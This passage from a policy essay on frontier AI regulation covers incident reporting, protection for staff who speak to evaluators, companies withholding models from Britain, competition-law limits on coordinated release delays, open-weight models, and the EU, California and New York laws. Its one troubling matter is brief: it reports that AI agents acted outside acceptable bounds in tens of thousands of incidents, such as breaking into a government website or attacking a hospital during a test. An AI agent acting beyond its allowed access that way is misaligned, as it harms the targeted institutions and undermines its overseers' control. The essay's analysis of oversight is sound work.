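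Aviation combines voluntary cooperation with legal powers. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could likewise reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own near miss, and keep the full penalty for one that hides an incident.

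The volume of reports would be a practical difficulty. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. If a regulator received 20,000 reports in a year, and each official could read ten a day over 220 working days, it would need about nine officials just to read them. The law would have to distinguish serious incidents, such as an agent breaking into a government website, from minor ones, such as an agent opening the wrong file.

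Confidential channels also have to protect employees. In early October OpenAI dismissed three members of staff, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if the staff who deal with evaluators fear for their jobs, they will be less candid under voluntary access than its defenders expect, and a statutory right to speak to the regulator would help.

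### A national law and a product that stays away

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that British law should supply the powers AISI lacks. A company could respond by keeping its model out of Britain. Anthropic has already done something similar by not giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release.

The US government can also keep a model from Britain. Byrne told ministers in July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that MPs warned about relying on allies for technology that the economy and national security need. Narayan's answer in July was to build leverage by securing enough chips, buying them from several suppliers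 and designing some in Britain. Chips would let Britain run more AI at home but would not give it a right to examine an unreleased American model.

Earlier disputes suggest that whether a company stays in a market depends on how burdensome it is to comply. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access about four weeks later with a few changes to its website: clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In July 2024, however, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle both images and text, because it found the rules unpredictable. Handing over a model's training records, or waiting three months, would be far more burdensome than the changes OpenAI made for Italy.

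British powers would also work unevenly. An order to pause training would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind in London. If a company trains its models in California, the regulator could restrict its sales to British customers but could not stop its agents from attacking a British hospital during a test. This limit is the best argument for Burnham's international approach. It is not a reason to wait for a treaty, and the Commons committee says explicitly that Britain should not.

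### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to release it. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would wait longer for a better product, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies intended it as a precaution.

Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and said this could look like "moat digging". Musk's proposal that rival companies test one another's models would raise a similar worry, since a tester could learn a competitor's secrets.

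A past case supports Ferguson's position. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had used technical meetings, which can be legal, to agree not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI companies given a broad exemption could likewise settle on the weakest safeguard that suited them all.

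But not every exchange needs an exemption. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, because the information is technical and contains little about prices or production. Warnings about a dangerous capability seem similar, but an agreement on the pace of development is much less so. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei now suggests, the companies would not need to make an agreement with one another. A legal duty is also safer for consumers, because legislators can debate it in public.

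### Models that anyone can download

An agreement between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI does not bind developers who have not signed it. The Commons committee is particularly concerned about Chinese companies, which increasingly release open-weight models that are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Nobody can shut off access to such a model once thousands of people have its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that even they do not always control a model when another company hosts it.

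In July, Narayan argued to MPs for openness. He said free software had let a child in his Welsh constituency build programs on a computer that cost a few pounds, and he wanted the same for AI. Open models also protect a country if a supplier, or the supplier's government, decides to cut it off. These benefits are substantial, and most downloadable models are probably harmless enough to leave alone.

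Strict rules for closed models could push some customers towards open ones with fewer safeguards, which is a reason to cover both. A British regulator cannot stop a company in China from publishing an open model, but it can set conditions for firms that host or sell the model in Britain. Parliament can also make harmful uses a crime, though neither measure would stop a determined attacker who runs the model on their own computers.

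Regulating closed models would still be worthwhile while they remain ahead of downloadable ones. If a dangerous ability appears first in a model that one company controls, early testing gives defenders some time to repair their systems before a downloadable model has the same ability. Rules on closed models will achieve less as that interval shortens.

### Laws that already impose duties

The European Union and several American states have legislated without waiting for an international agreement. The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

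| | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Stopping a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | No such power in the act | No such power in the act |
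| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20bn, the largest EU fine is

3% × €20bn = €600m

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model, so a company can't avoid a fine simply by withholding evidence. In the compliance condition, a €600m fine with a 25% chance of discovery outweighs any gain below €150m. At the same chance of discovery, a single $1m fine in California outweighs only gains below $250,000, which is trivial for a leading developer. But the EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which companies can challenge in court.

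California's law does more through disclosure than through fines. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and the act protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York will add an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois has chosen audits. These address the weakest part of the other two laws, because a published framework does not show that the company follows it. As with Responsible Care, the value of the audits will depend on whether auditors check more than procedures.

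The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules, on the grounds that a patchwork of them would stifle the industry. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Companies that say they want one national standard have a fair complaint about the patchwork. But until Congress passes such a standard, removing the state laws would leave most of these duties without legal force.

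These powers are largely untested. New York's had not taken effect by early December 2026. The lawsuit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November shows that a state is willing to take a leading developer to court, but it is unclear how far the case relies on the frontier AI act, and it may not lead to a penalty. It is also unclear whether the Commission has formally used its new powers against any developer. They were only four months old, and cases that end in large fines usually take much longer.
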